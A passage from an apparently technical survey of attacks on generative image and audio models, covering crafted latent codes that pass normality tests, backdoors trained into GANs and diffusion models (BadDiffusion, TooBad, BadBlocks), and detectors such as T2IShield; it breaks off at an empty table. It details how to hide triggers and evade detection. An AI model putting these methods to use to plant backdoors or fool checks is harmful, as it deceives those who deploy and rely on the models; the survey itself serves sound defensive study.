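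Mohus and colleagues consider it unrealistic to check all pairs of features because the work increases rapidly with the number of features. This seems too pessimistic for labelled features, since CelebA's 40 labelled attributes form only 780 pairs, which a computer can count in moments. Interpreting the result is harder. If the defender tests every pair at the 5% level, about 39 will look suspicious even in a clean model, and stricter tests require more images. The defender also needs a trustworthy dataset to supply the correct correlations, and an attacker can choose features that nobody has labelled.

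## Can a crafted input alone force an output outside the data domain?

A face generator can produce something that isn't a face even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (2019), Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi searched for latent codes that made trained GANs reproduce images from unrelated datasets, without changing the GANs' weights. For example, they made a publicly available celebrity face generator produce a handwritten digit. Sun and colleagues cite this work when they give the example of a portrait generator that produces shoes. In contrast, Kos and colleagues attacked VAEs to get the kinds of image that the model had learned to reconstruct.

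### An ordinary code with an out-of-domain output

Pasquini and colleagues define an out-domain example as an output $\hat{x} = G(\hat{z})$ that meets two conditions:

$$p_X(\hat{x}) \le \epsilon_x \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_Z(\hat{z} \notin \mathcal{Z}) \le \epsilon_z$$

Here $p_X$ is the distribution of the real data, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of codes that ordinary sampling produces, and both $\epsilon$ terms are negligible probabilities. The output must be very improbable as real data, and the code must look like a genuine random draw. The researchers call such a code an out-domain latent vector. Without the condition on the code, an attacker could use extreme entries such as the −100 in Salem and colleagues' trigger, which a simple check would reject. Nobody can compute $p_X$ for a photograph, so the researchers meet the condition on the output by choosing target images from datasets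 with different content.

The earlier example with single numbers shows how both conditions can hold at once. The real data lie around −2 and +2. Suppose a generator takes one number $z$ from a standard normal distribution and returns the data value of the same rank, so that the median code gives the median of the data. This generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. Its most probable code, 0, gives the output 0, which falls in the nearly empty gap between the two groups. An attacker can produce this output by entering 0, but users who draw codes at random hardly ever see one like it. Outputs between −0.1 and 0.1 come only from codes within about 0.00007 of zero, and a random draw lands there about once in 17,000 times.

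Ordinary codes can produce outputs in the gap between the two groups, because the generator has to cross it to get from one group to the other. They never produce an output as far out as 10, which would need a code of about 16, and any check would reject that code. An attacker can therefore force some outputs outside the domain but not others.

### A website that checks the code first

Pasquini and colleagues imagine a website where visitors make pictures with a GAN and supply the latent code, directly or indirectly. An attacker finds and submits a code that produces an offensive image. Such sites often store and share visitors' pictures, so the image appears on the owner's own pages. The researchers compare this to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious content in a web page that visitors trust.

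The attacker needs white-box access, which Pasquini and colleagues note is possible with openly released generators and with sites that run the generator in the visitor's browser to reduce the load on the server. If the browser also sends the finished picture back to the site, the attacker could replace it with any other picture without searching for a code. The attack is therefore only useful if the site receives a code and generates the picture itself. A site could prevent the attack by drawing every code at random on its own server, but visitors would then lose any feature that lets them adjust the code.

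In the paper, the defender instead runs a statistical test on each submitted code and never looks at the picture. The entries of a genuine code are independent draws from one distribution, so a single code with 100 entries is a sample of 100 numbers. The test measures how well these numbers fit a standard normal distribution, and the site generates a picture only if the p-value is at least 0.05. The researchers report results for the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to extreme values. Two other common tests, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Shapiro–Wilk, led to the same decisions.

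### The moment penalty

The search uses the two-term evasion loss from earlier, with a penalty on the code's moments as its second term:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_{z} \; d(\dot{x}, G(z)) + \rho(z), \qquad \rho(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i \left(\mu_Z(i) - \tilde{\mu}_z(i)\right)^2$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is the target image and $d$ is the distance to it. The penalty $\rho$ compares the moments of the code with those expected of a random draw. The $i$-th moment of the code, $\tilde{\mu}_z(i)$, is the average of its entries, each raised to the power $i$. $\mu_Z(i)$ is the theoretical value of that moment, and $\omega_i$ is a weight. For a standard normal distribution, the first four moments are 0, 1, 0 and 3, and the researchers used all four.

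An earlier method for finding the latent code of an image penalised only the mean and the standard deviation. A code with half its entries at +1 and the other half at −1 has the correct mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, although no normal sample looks like this. Its third moment is also correct, but its fourth is 1 instead of 3, so the longer penalty, which includes the fourth moment, penalises such a code.

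The program starts from a random code and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the loss. In their survey, Sun and colleagues say the evasion code should stay close to the original code, but Pasquini and colleagues let it end up far from where it started as long as its entries still look normal.

### How closely the outputs matched

The researchers trained DCGANs, an early type of GAN built from convolutional networks, on three datasets. CIFAR10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, SVHN contains house numbers, and ColorMNIST contains handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds. The 128 target images came in equal parts from four other datasets of handwritten characters, celebrity faces, shoes, and assorted photographs from classes that CIFAR10 lacks. All images were 32 × 32 pixels.

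The table gives the mean squared error between target and output for normally distributed codes, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures in brackets are the errors without the moment penalty.

| Training data | 100 latent dimensions | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.0106 (0.0089) | 0.0051 (0.0039) | 0.0037 (0.0027) |
| SVHN | 0.0186 (0.0115) | 0.0114 (0.0070) | 0.0095 (0.0053) |
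| ColorMNIST | 0.0631 (0.0405) | 0.0529 (0.0292) | 0.0437 (0.0259) |

With the penalty, all of these codes passed the test. The researchers also trained generators with uniformly distributed codes and found no relevant difference. However, their table lists identical CIFAR10 results for uniform codes with 100 and 256 dimensions, which is probably a copying error.

An error of 0.0037 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.06 per colour value, or 15 of the usual 255 steps, so the output looks like a slightly rough copy of the target. For ColorMNIST, the deviation is still 53 steps with 512 dimensions, which the researchers count as a failure. For comparison, a blank picture in the target's average colour has an error equal to the variance of the target's colour values. If those values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the error is 0.0625, about the same as that of the ColorMNIST generator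 with 100 dimensions.

Passing the test makes the copies less accurate. The penalty raises the error by 20–36% for CIFAR10 and by 56–82% for the other two datasets. But the penalty doesn't explain why ColorMNIST fails. Even without the penalty, the best ColorMNIST generator has seven times the error of the best CIFAR10 generator with the penalty.

The perfect pass rate is a little suspicious. A test at the 5% level rejects one genuine code in 20, so about six of 128 genuine codes should fail, and the chance that all 128 pass is only about 0.14%. The penalty pulls the crafted codes' moments closer to their theoretical values than those of real draws typically are. A defender who collected many codes from the same visitor could look for an unusually high pass rate. This would not help against an attacker who submits a single code, and an attacker could also weaken the penalty, which would make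 the copies more accurate.

### What the generator can reach

As in the attacks on VAEs, the attacker can only get images that the model can already produce, so the best result is the image in the generator's range closest to the target. A 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. A generator with a 100-dimensional code can vary its output in at most 100 independent ways at any point, so almost all possible images lie outside its range. With a 512-dimensional code, the range is larger and the nearest image tends to be closer to the target, as the table shows.

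The training data matter even more in these experiments. The CIFAR10 generator, with only 100 dimensions, has a quarter of the error of the ColorMNIST generator with 512. Pasquini and colleagues had added coloured backgrounds to ColorMNIST to widen the range of colours, but left the digits as simple as before. The ColorMNIST generator's failure therefore suggests that a generator needs varied shapes and textures, as well as colours, to assemble an unfamiliar picture. A sequence of images from their face generator shows how this may work. As the latent code moves from a normal face to a handwritten digit, the black hair and forehead reflection gradually deform into parts of the digit.

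To measure variety, the researchers estimated the entropy of 210 images from each training set, which is higher when pixel values are more varied. Error was lower for datasets with higher entropy, but the comparison covers only three datasets, which also differ in many other ways. The researchers also found that some GANs with a ResNet architecture, in which connections skip over layers, resisted the attack even when trained on CIFAR10. They suspect the architecture caused this resistance but did not establish it.

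A failed search also doesn't prove that the generator can't produce the picture. Gradient descent may stop at a code that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so the reported errors are upper limits on the distance to the generator's range. The resistant GANs may have a smaller range, or they may be harder to search.

Researchers who edit photographs with GANs have met the same limit, because they first need a latent code that reproduces the photograph, which may differ from anything in the training data. *GAN Inversion* (2021), a survey of these methods, reports that a generator trained on ordinary face photographs could also reconstruct paintings and caricatures of faces, but that images with features absent from the training data can easily lead to unexpected results. An attacker who needs an output beyond the generator's range has to change the generator, for example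 by training a backdoor into it.

### When the defender chooses the class

Pasquini and colleagues also tried the attack on conditional generators, where the defender fixes the class label and the visitor supplies only the latent code. They replaced $G(z)$ with $G(z, y)$ in the loss, kept the label $y$ constant during each search, and repeated the search with all ten labels for each target image.

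| Training data | 100 latent dimensions | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, class fixed | 0.0235 | 0.0131 | 0.0091 |
| SVHN, class fixed | 0.0267 | 0.0169 | 0.0163 |

Every code again passed the test, and the class the defender chose made little difference. A generator set to draw ships could copy a face about as well as one set to draw frogs. The errors for CIFAR10 were more than twice as large as before, but still far below those of the ColorMNIST generators without a fixed class. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the increase to the conditional setup. However, the conditional generators' training objective also included a classification task, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase comes from fixing the label. They did not report conditional results for ColorMNIST because the attack had already failed in the easier case, without a fixed class.

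### Crafted starting noise in diffusion models

An attacker can also make a diffusion model produce images from outside its domain without changing its weights. The generator's range limits the attacker much less in this case, but it is harder to make the input look genuine.

The evidence comes from DDIM, a deterministic way of running a diffusion model. It adds no fresh noise during generation, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. The process can also run approximately in reverse, which is called inversion. The program takes a finished picture and adds the noise that the model predicts, instead of removing it, until it reaches starting noise from which the model can reproduce the picture.

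Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, inverted pictures with a model trained only on dog faces. The mean absolute error of the reconstructions was 0.073 for both dogs and human faces, 0.074 for churches and 0.067 for galaxies, so the model reproduced galaxies slightly better than dogs. The size of the starting noise helps explain the difference from GANs. For a colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels, the noise has 196,608 entries, as many as the picture itself, whereas each target for Pasquini and colleagues' generators had to be encoded in 512 numbers or fewer.

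However, this starting noise is not an ordinary random draw. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the inverted codes of dog pictures from those of other pictures. It was 97% accurate for human faces, 99% for bedrooms and churches, and 100% for the two kinds of astronomical image. A defender could use such a classifier, but would need examples of the attacker's codes to train it. Zhu and colleagues also compared inverted codes only with each other, whereas a website would have to tell them from genuine noise.

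Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, made that comparison for pictures the models themselves had generated. Neighbouring entries are independent in genuine noise but often correlated in inverted codes, and the entries in inverted codes also vary too little where the picture is smooth, such as in a plain sky. The researchers divided the codes into small patches and averaged the 20 strongest correlations in each.

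| Model | Genuine noise | Inverted codes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFloyd IF | 0.039 | 0.498 |
| ADM, 256 × 256 pixels | 0.039 | 0.161 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.036 | 0.155 |
| Latent diffusion model for faces | 0.039 | 0.045 |

A test for correlations would catch most of these codes, though the last model's codes are hard to tell from genuine noise. An attacker could try to remove the correlations. Staniszewski and colleagues found that most of the problem arises in the first steps of the inversion. When they replaced these steps by adding random noise in the ordinary way, the correlations largely disappeared and the reconstructions were no worse. They wanted to make pictures easier to edit, and did not test whether the new codes escape detection or whether the method works for pictures outside the domain.

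The moment penalty would not be enough to remove such patterns. Sorting the entries of genuine noise from lowest to highest turns it into a smooth gradient, but leaves every moment and the result of the Anderson–Darling test unchanged. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) demonstrated this weakness by using a checkerboard as the starting noise for the image model FLUX. The checkerboard was still clearly visible after 10,000 rounds of optimisation with moment-based penalties.

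Hwang and colleagues' solution adds a penalty on the power spectrum, which measures the strength of each coarse or fine repeating pattern. Genuine noise contains all of these patterns at about the same average strength, while a checkerboard concentrates its strength in a few. The combined penalty turned the checkerboard into something that looked like noise and gave a clean picture. They developed it for users who adjust the starting noise to get more attractive pictures, but an attacker could also add it to the loss. It is less suitable as a test for the defender because, as the researchers warn, a low penalty doesn't guarantee that the noise is Gaussian.

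A website can disrupt the attack more simply by adding fresh noise at each step, as Ho and colleagues' original method does. If the server draws this noise, the attacker can't compensate for it in advance. Zhu and colleagues show a human face that a model trained on dogs had reconstructed from inverted noise. As they added more fresh noise, the face looked more like a dog. The evidence for this defence is a series of example pictures, without a measured success rate.

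The website could also check the finished picture, which Pasquini and colleagues mention but did not test. A classifier should easily notice a digit among faces, but attackers can craft the starting noise to fool a classifier too. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) does this by making small, bounded changes to the noise until a standard image classifier mislabels the picture, although the picture hardly changes and stays inside the domain. It makes the search much faster by computing the gradient through a single denoising step. One gradient took 1.6 seconds, compared with 19 and 30 seconds for two methods that go through the whole process. To get a digit past the check on a face generator, the noise would have to produce the digit and fool the classifier at the same time.

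None of these studies carried out the full attack on a diffusion model, in which the target lies outside the domain and the starting noise must pass a test. In the closest case, *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) examined text-to-image models from which developers had deliberately removed a concept. It found that the models could still reproduce images of that concept from starting noise about as probable as the noise for ordinary images. The paper measured probability from the overall size of the noise entries, which, like the moment penalty, doesn't detect patterns among them.

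## How can tampering with training make a model produce outputs outside its domain?

An attacker who can interfere with training can teach a generator to draw images it otherwise couldn't. Pasquini and colleagues could only look for the closest image within a trained GAN's range, and some targets were too far away. In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) instead taught generators of handwritten digits and of small photographs to draw a cartoon devil's face for one latent code and to produce normal outputs for all others. They chose the devil because it looks nothing like the training images.

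Rawat and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a tampered model for others to download. Training StyleGAN reportedly takes more than 41 days on one high-end graphics card, so a company may prefer to download a trained copy. Someone, such as an insider, must later enter the right code to produce the devil. The researchers argue that the company could suffer even if nobody enters the code. If it learned that its generator could produce illegal or offensive pictures, it would probably have to shut the generator down and check everything it had made with it.

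### Two objectives in one loss

The attacker chooses a distribution of trigger codes, $P_{trigger}$, and a distribution of target outputs, $P_{target}$. Users draw their codes from $P_{sample}$, usually a standard normal distribution. The tampered generator $G^*$ has to meet two objectives:

- Target fidelity: codes from $P_{trigger}$ give outputs that follow $P_{target}$.
- Stealth: codes from $P_{sample}$ give outputs that follow the distribution of the real data.

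The loss function has one term for each:

$$L_{adv} = L_{stealth} + \lambda L_{fidelity}, \qquad L_{fidelity} = \|G^*(z_{trigger}) - x_{target}\|^2$$

The fidelity term shown here is for a single trigger and a single target image. A larger $\lambda$ brings the triggered output closer to the target but also changes the ordinary outputs more. In practice, any $\lambda$ between 1 and 100 gave an effective attack. Rawat and colleagues think this wide range worked because their GAN generators, with over 2.3 million weights each, had more capacity than they needed, and that an attacker would have to tune $\lambda$ more carefully for much smaller models.

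### Why adding target images to the data failed

Mixing pictures of the devil into the training set would expose the attack, because a GAN that learned the mixture would produce devils for ordinary codes and users would soon see one. It also wouldn't tie the devil to a code that the attacker knows, because the data contain no latent codes. When Rawat and colleagues tried it, devils had to make up at least 10% of the training data before the generator produced them reasonably well. By then, the ordinary outputs had suffered and training had become unstable.

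Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, had already found a way to connect the target to a trigger. They train one generator against two discriminators. The first compares outputs for ordinary codes with the real training data. The second, $D_{bd}$, compares outputs for triggered codes with pictures from the target distribution. The generator tries to maximise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z))] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D_{bd}(G(z_{bd}))]$$

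where $z_{bd}$ is a code with the −100 trigger. In their own experiments, the targets stayed inside the domain. The triggered digit generator drew only the digits 0 to 4, for example, and the triggered face generator drew only women. The FID for ordinary codes was within about 2% of a clean GAN's on all three datasets.

Salem and colleagues went further with autoencoders, using a coloured square in a corner of the input image as the trigger. They trained a face autoencoder to return the photographic negative of any picture with the square. Few people would count a negative as a normal portrait. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for the negatives and 0.0031 for ordinary reconstructions.

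A cruder attack meets both objectives perfectly. The attacker adds a second generator that draws devils to a clean one, along with a rule that sends trigger codes to the second and all other codes to the first. Anyone who opens the model file can see the extra branch, but someone who only sees the outputs through an online service has practically no chance of noticing it.

### Three ways to train the backdoor

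Rawat and colleagues wanted an attack that leaves no such branch and, if possible, works on a model that somebody else has already trained. They developed three methods, which differ mainly in the stealth term:

- TrAIL (training with adversarial loss) trains the generator from scratch. The stealth term is the ordinary loss of a GAN or VAE, so the attacker needs the training data and a working training program.
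- ReD (retraining with distillation) starts from a clean generator $G$. The stealth term is $\mathbb{E}_z\|G^*(z) - G(z)\|^2$, which makes the tampered generator imitate the clean one on random codes. The attacker needs no training data, because the clean generator supplies the correct outputs.
- ReX (retraining with expansion) uses the same loss as ReD but freezes all the original weights. It adds new units beside the old ones in several layers and trains only these. Blocks of zeros in the weight matrices keep the two groups apart until the last expanded layer combines their results.

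The table gives the results for CIFAR10. Distances are squared differences summed over the 3,072 colour values of a picture. The last column comes from a gradient descent search for the code whose output is closest to the devil.

| Generator | Distance from the devil when triggered | FID | Closest of a million random outputs | Closest output found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 51.4 | 1,078 | 263 |
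| BAAAN | 1.02 | 54.3 | 337 | 0.22 |
| TrAIL | 2.26 | 53.6 | 857 | 0.51 |
| ReD | 0.003 | 51.5 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 0.003 | 51.6 | 1,078 | 363 |

If the colour values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in this type of generator, a distance of 263 corresponds to a typical error of 37 steps per colour value on the usual 0–255 scale. The best devil the search could get from the clean generator was therefore a rough copy. With ReD and ReX, the error is about an eighth of a step, so the copy is effectively exact. BAAAN's error of about two steps would also be hard to see. The four attacks differ more in how they affect the other outputs and how easily a defender can find them.

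### Larger models and larger targets

Rawat and colleagues made a face-generating StyleGAN produce a stop sign to show that the attack works beyond small test models. StyleGAN feeds identical copies of its intermediate code, a vector of 512 numbers, to 18 places in the network that draws the picture. If each place receives a different vector, the network can draw many things other than faces. The researchers searched for 18 vectors that produced a stop sign. They then replaced the copying step with a new layer and trained it to output these vectors for the trigger and the usual copies for other codes.

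The attack took less than a day on one graphics card. The new layer increased the number of weights by 4.7 million, or about 18%, and changed the ordinary faces by just over 2% per pixel on average. The stop sign had visible flaws, which were already there after the search for the 18 vectors. The drawing network could produce the stop sign before the attack, and the backdoor only made it possible to produce it from an ordinary latent code. Whether a picture is outside a model's range can therefore depend on which of the model's inputs the attacker controls.

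The method also worked on sound. A generator of one-second piano excerpts produced a drum sound for each of ten triggers. ReD and ReX copied the drum about equally well, but ReD distorted the ordinary piano excerpts far more. Their average squared distance from the clean outputs was 3,029 with ReD and 1.4 with ReX.

The target can also be a whole distribution of outputs. In another experiment, a digit generator drew clothes on a white background whenever the first 50 of the code's 100 entries were zero, and the other 50 entries determined which item appeared. The FID for the clothes was 0.97 with ReD and 3.67 with ReX, compared with 0.41 for a generator trained only on clothes. ReX was again stealthier, changing the ordinary digits much less.

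### Which codes can serve as triggers?

Rawat and colleagues prove two propositions about triggers. The first gives conditions that any successful backdoor must meet. A generator returns exactly one output for each code, so the attacker needs at least as many triggers as targets. Ten different pictures need at least ten triggers, and a continuous range of clothes needs a continuous range of codes. If the targets lie outside the domain, the triggers must also have zero probability under $P_{sample}$. Otherwise users would get a target at some fixed rate, and the ordinary outputs would no longer match the distribution of the real data.

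Any single code meets the zero-probability condition, because a continuous distribution gives every exact value a probability of zero, including values that look typical. The trigger can therefore be an ordinary random draw, which would normally pass the statistical tests that Pasquini and colleagues' imagined website applies.

The researchers compared three triggers, which were a code sampled in the usual way, a code of all zeros and a code in which every entry was 100. ReD and ReX worked with all three, but TrAIL failed with the all-zeros code. On CIFAR10, its triggered output was then at a distance of 257 from the devil image, almost as far as the clean generator's closest output. On digits, the FID rose from about 8 to 278.

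If the trigger is an ordinary draw, the attacker also may not need access to the input. Computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed. An attacker who knows or guesses the seed can work out in advance which codes the victim will draw and choose one as the trigger. The attacker can also set the seed in example code published with the model. This would not look unusual, because StyleGAN's own example code sets a fixed seed.

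### Random sampling and targeted search

Under Proposition 2, a defender who samples at random has a nonzero probability of finding something abnormal if three conditions hold: the trigger is among the codes that users may draw, there is a gap between the targets and the real data, and the generator is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the code never makes the output jump.

In the number example, suppose a tampered generator returns 10 for the code 1, where it should return a number near 2. As the code moves away from 1, the output has to come back down through 9, 8 and 7, which also lie outside the domain. If the output is back to normal once the code is 0.001 away from 1 in either direction, about one random code in 2,000 will produce an abnormal output.

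In a realistic latent space, however, the probability that a random code produces an abnormal output can be too small to matter. Rawat and colleagues imagine a very careless attack that makes the output abnormal for every code with only positive entries. If codes have 128 entries, the probability that a random code has only positive entries is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The attacker can also shrink the set of codes that produce abnormal outputs by training the generator to switch to the target very abruptly.

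This held in the experiments, where none of the million random outputs from each tampered generator resembled the devil. For ReD and ReX, the closest output was about as far from the devil as the clean generator's closest output. The methods that train from scratch came a little closer to it. On CIFAR10, the closest output was at a distance of 337 for BAAAN and 857 for TrAIL, compared with 1,078 for the clean generator, but even 337 means a typical error of 42 colour steps.

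A search works much better if the defender knows what to look for. With a picture of the devil as its target, gradient descent found a code that reproduced it in the BAAAN, TrAIL and ReD generators, but it failed on ReX for both digits and photographs. Rawat and colleagues suspect that the separation between old and new units makes the gradients vanish, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. Searching for codes that strongly activate the added units worked better on ReX, but a defender would first have to know which units were added. The original search also worked against ReX on a VAE with only 195,000 weights.

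The search got no closer than 363 to the devil in the ReX generator, even though a code existed that reproduced the devil almost perfectly. It could therefore have missed a good code in the clean generator too, where it got no closer than 263. That result suggests that no input to the clean generator would have produced a good devil, but does not prove it.

ReX has another weakness, because anyone who inspects its weight matrices can see the blocks of zeros. The StyleGAN version lacks this sign, since its new layer looks normal. Rawat and colleagues recommend combining several checks because no single one catches every attack. The most powerful check, the targeted search, depends on guessing the target, so a search for images of devils would miss a model altered to produce a stop sign.

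### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the target. Rawat and colleagues adapted fine-pruning, which Ding and colleagues also tested on their traffic-light attack. In the digit generators, they switched off the least active half of the units in one layer, measured on 10,000 random codes. This changed ordinary digits little. When given the trigger, the ReX generator went back to drawing a digit, while the TrAIL and ReD generators drew a damaged devil. The BAAAN generator still drew the devil almost unchanged.

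The other method trains a new generator to imitate the suspect one on random codes. The trigger practically never appears among these codes, so the new generator isn't trained to produce the devil. Its outputs on the trigger were between 980 and 2,314 away from the devil, depending on the attack, and the backdoor was gone in all four cases. This method takes much more computing power than pruning, and the researchers doubt that it is practical for very large models. A company that downloaded a model because it could not train its own may not be able to do this either.

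### Changing the noising process of a diffusion model

An attacker can tamper with a diffusion model, which has no discriminator to duplicate, by altering the gradual addition of noise during training. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced such an attack, called BadDiffusion. Its trigger is a pattern in the starting noise. In the paper's main example, a model of celebrity faces produces a picture of a cat when the noise contains a pair of glasses. For CIFAR10, the targets include a shoe and a hat, neither of which belongs to any of the dataset's ten classes.

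Clean training pictures go through the usual process and end as pure noise. For the poisoned examples, the program starts from the target $x'_0$ and ends at noise centred on $r$, a training picture with the trigger pasted onto it:

$$q(x'_t \mid x'_0) = \mathcal{N}\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'_0 + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r,\; (1-\bar\alpha_t) I\right)$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $1-\beta$ over the first $t$ steps, which falls from 1 to almost 0. At the start, the formula gives the target alone. When $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ has fallen to ½, the result is half target and half trigger picture, plus noise with a variance of 0.75. By the end, almost nothing is left but the trigger picture and noise.

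The network learns to reverse both processes. For clean examples it predicts the added noise, as usual. For poisoned ones it predicts the noise plus a correction proportional to $r$, which moves the sample away from the trigger and towards the target. The program that generates pictures is unchanged, so a user who inspects it finds nothing wrong. To produce the target, the attacker only has to start the program from noise that contains the trigger.

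To do this, an attacker must control the training program as well as the data. An attacker who can only put altered pictures on the web, as Nightshade's users do, cannot change how someone else's program adds noise. Chou and colleagues therefore assume, like Rawat and colleagues, that the attacker publishes a finished model. The victim checks its FID and accepts it if the score is as good as advertised. The attacker only needs to fine-tune a clean public model for a few rounds, rather than train one from scratch.

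*Diff-Cleanse* (2024) writes attacks of this type in a common form, $x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t \epsilon + c_t r$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise. The attacks differ in how the three coefficients change over time. VillanDiffusion, a later attack from the BadDiffusion team, keeps BadDiffusion's coefficients for standard diffusion models but changes the loss so that the backdoor also works with faster ways to generate pictures.

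In TrojDiff (Chen, Song and Li, 2023), the noising process ends at a different kind of noise. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) describes it as a blend of random noise and the trigger, such as a picture of Hello Kitty. A coefficient between 0 and 1 sets how noisy the blend is. TrojDiff adds the trigger on a separate schedule, while BadDiffusion ties it to the existing noise schedule.

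The targets of TrojDiff closely match Sun and colleagues' classification. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds: a category of pictures, a single picture, and targets outside the training distribution. A single picture may lie inside or outside the domain, so the list combines two choices: where the target lies and whether it is one picture or many. Sun and colleagues' category of outputs fixed in advance covers all of these.

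### How many poisoned examples does the attacker need?

Chou and colleagues report that BadDiffusion takes effect when 5% of the training examples are poisoned. *PureDiffusion* (2024), which develops a defence, gives 5–20% as the usual range of poison rates. In *TooBad*, Truong and Le (2026) tested VillanDiffusion on CIFAR10 with a stop sign as the trigger and a fedora as the target. The attack succeeded in 96% of attempts at a poison rate of 10%, but in only 38% at 5%. The studies used different samplers and training settings, so the minimum effective poison rate probably depends on these as well as on the attack.

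Truong and Le also noticed that some triggers work much better than others under identical training. A clean model that starts from noise with a stop sign in it already produces something strange, and by chance this may lie closer to the fedora for one trigger than for another. Their attack, also called TooBad, therefore chooses the trigger by optimisation before it touches the weights. It looks for the pattern $\delta$ that minimises

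$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left\|a(t)\,\hat{x}_0 + b(t)\,\epsilon - M_\theta(\epsilon + \delta,\, t)\right\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_0$ is the fedora, and $a(t)$ and $b(t)$ are the coefficients of the clean noising process. $M_\theta(\epsilon+\delta, t)$ is what the clean model has made of the triggered noise by step $t$. The first two terms are what a noisy fedora would look like at that step. This stage resembles Pasquini and colleagues' search, and fine-tuning then covers the remaining distance.

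The table gives the share of triggered outputs that matched the fedora. UIBDiffusion is an earlier attack with an almost invisible trigger.

| Poisoned share of the training data | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 3% | 3% | 7% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

TooBad also needed only three to five rounds of fine-tuning at a poisoning rate of 5% or 10%, while the other two needed 30 to 50 to come close. Finding the trigger took about five minutes, compared with two hours for 50 rounds of fine-tuning. Pictures of a cat and a stop sign worked about as well as the fedora. On another type of diffusion model, the noise-conditional score network, every attack needed far more poisoned data. TooBad reached 69% at a poisoning rate of 25%, and the others failed completely at rates below 50%.

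In the main scenario of Truong and Le, the attacker fine-tunes the model and then publishes it, so they can poison as much of the data as they like. A low poison rate therefore matters less than it would for an attacker who can only contribute data, though it still shortens training and does less damage to the ordinary outputs. It would matter more to an insider who has to hide the altered examples from colleagues.

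To make the trigger hard to detect, TooBad limits each of the trigger's entries to 0.15 and sets four-fifths of them to zero. On pictures as small as those in CIFAR10, these limits should cause some ordinary noise to activate the backdoor too. They keep the centre of the triggered noise within about 3.7 standard deviations of the centre of ordinary noise, so the two normal distributions overlap. A model that turns 99% of the triggered noise into fedoras must therefore turn at least 8% of the ordinary noise into fedoras, however well the attacker trains it. For a 98% success rate, the minimum is about 5%.

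A user would soon notice one fedora in every 12 or 20 pictures. But Truong and Le report that TooBad damaged the FID less than the other attacks in tests with poison rates of up to 5%. Either the triggers were stronger in practice than the stated limits allow, or the models leaked more than this comparison suggests. The problem disappears with larger pictures, because at 256 × 256 pixels the same limits allow a distance of about 30 standard deviations between the two kinds of noise, so they practically never overlap.

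### Changing fewer weights

Triggers are more convenient for the attacker in text-to-image models, because they can be part of the prompt. One trigger in *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a Greek letter that looks like an ordinary "o". Since Stable Diffusion is a general-purpose model, the target is outside the domain only in the sense that it is unrelated to the prompt.

The attack retrains only parts of the final stage of the denoising network, where the picture returns to full size. These parts contain 18 million of the model's 1,066 million weights. One pass through 20,000 examples took 1.4 hours and 5.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, so an attacker can use an ordinary gaming computer. VillanDiffusion, which changes all the weights, needed 9.5 hours and 21.4 gigabytes.

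| Model | Success rate | FID, clean | FID, with backdoor | Structural similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.95% | 17.98 | 18.78 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 99.82% | 24.74 | 22.23 | 0.71 |
| Realistic Vision 4.0 | 99.97% | 19.97 | 19.37 | 0.81 |

The FID barely rose on the first model and fell on the other two, so a victim who checks only this score would have no reason to reject the models. The success rates look better than TooBad's, but the copies match their targets less closely than TooBad's fedoras, which reached a structural similarity of 0.96 at a poison rate of 10%. Wu and colleagues found that BadBlocks struggled to produce detailed targets below that rate, because so few weights have to store the whole picture.

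Applying the same restriction to BadDiffusion in an image-to-image task lowered the FID from 23–25 to 17–19, depending on the trigger, while the success rate stayed at about 98%. Retraining more blocks did not strengthen the BadBlocks backdoor and sometimes weakened it.

Restricting the changes also hides them from one type of detector. In a text-to-image model, attention maps record which parts of the picture each word influences. When a trigger controls the picture, the maps of different words become unusually similar. The T2IShield detector looks for this similarity in the average over all blocks. BadBlocks leaves most blocks unchanged, so their normal maps dominate the average. For five triggers, the detection rate fell from 94–97% to 9–11%. A detector that examined each block separately might still detect the difference.

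### Detectors for diffusion models

Several defences against triggers in the starting noise try to reconstruct the trigger from the suspect model, then judge whether the result looks like a real trigger. Truong and Le tested three of them, including the one from *PureDiffusion*. The table shows the share of backdoor cases each defence caught, with and without the two limits on TooBad's trigger.

| Defence | VillanDiffusion | TooBad, entries of any size | TooBad, any number of entries | TooBad, both limits |
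|---|---|---|---|---|
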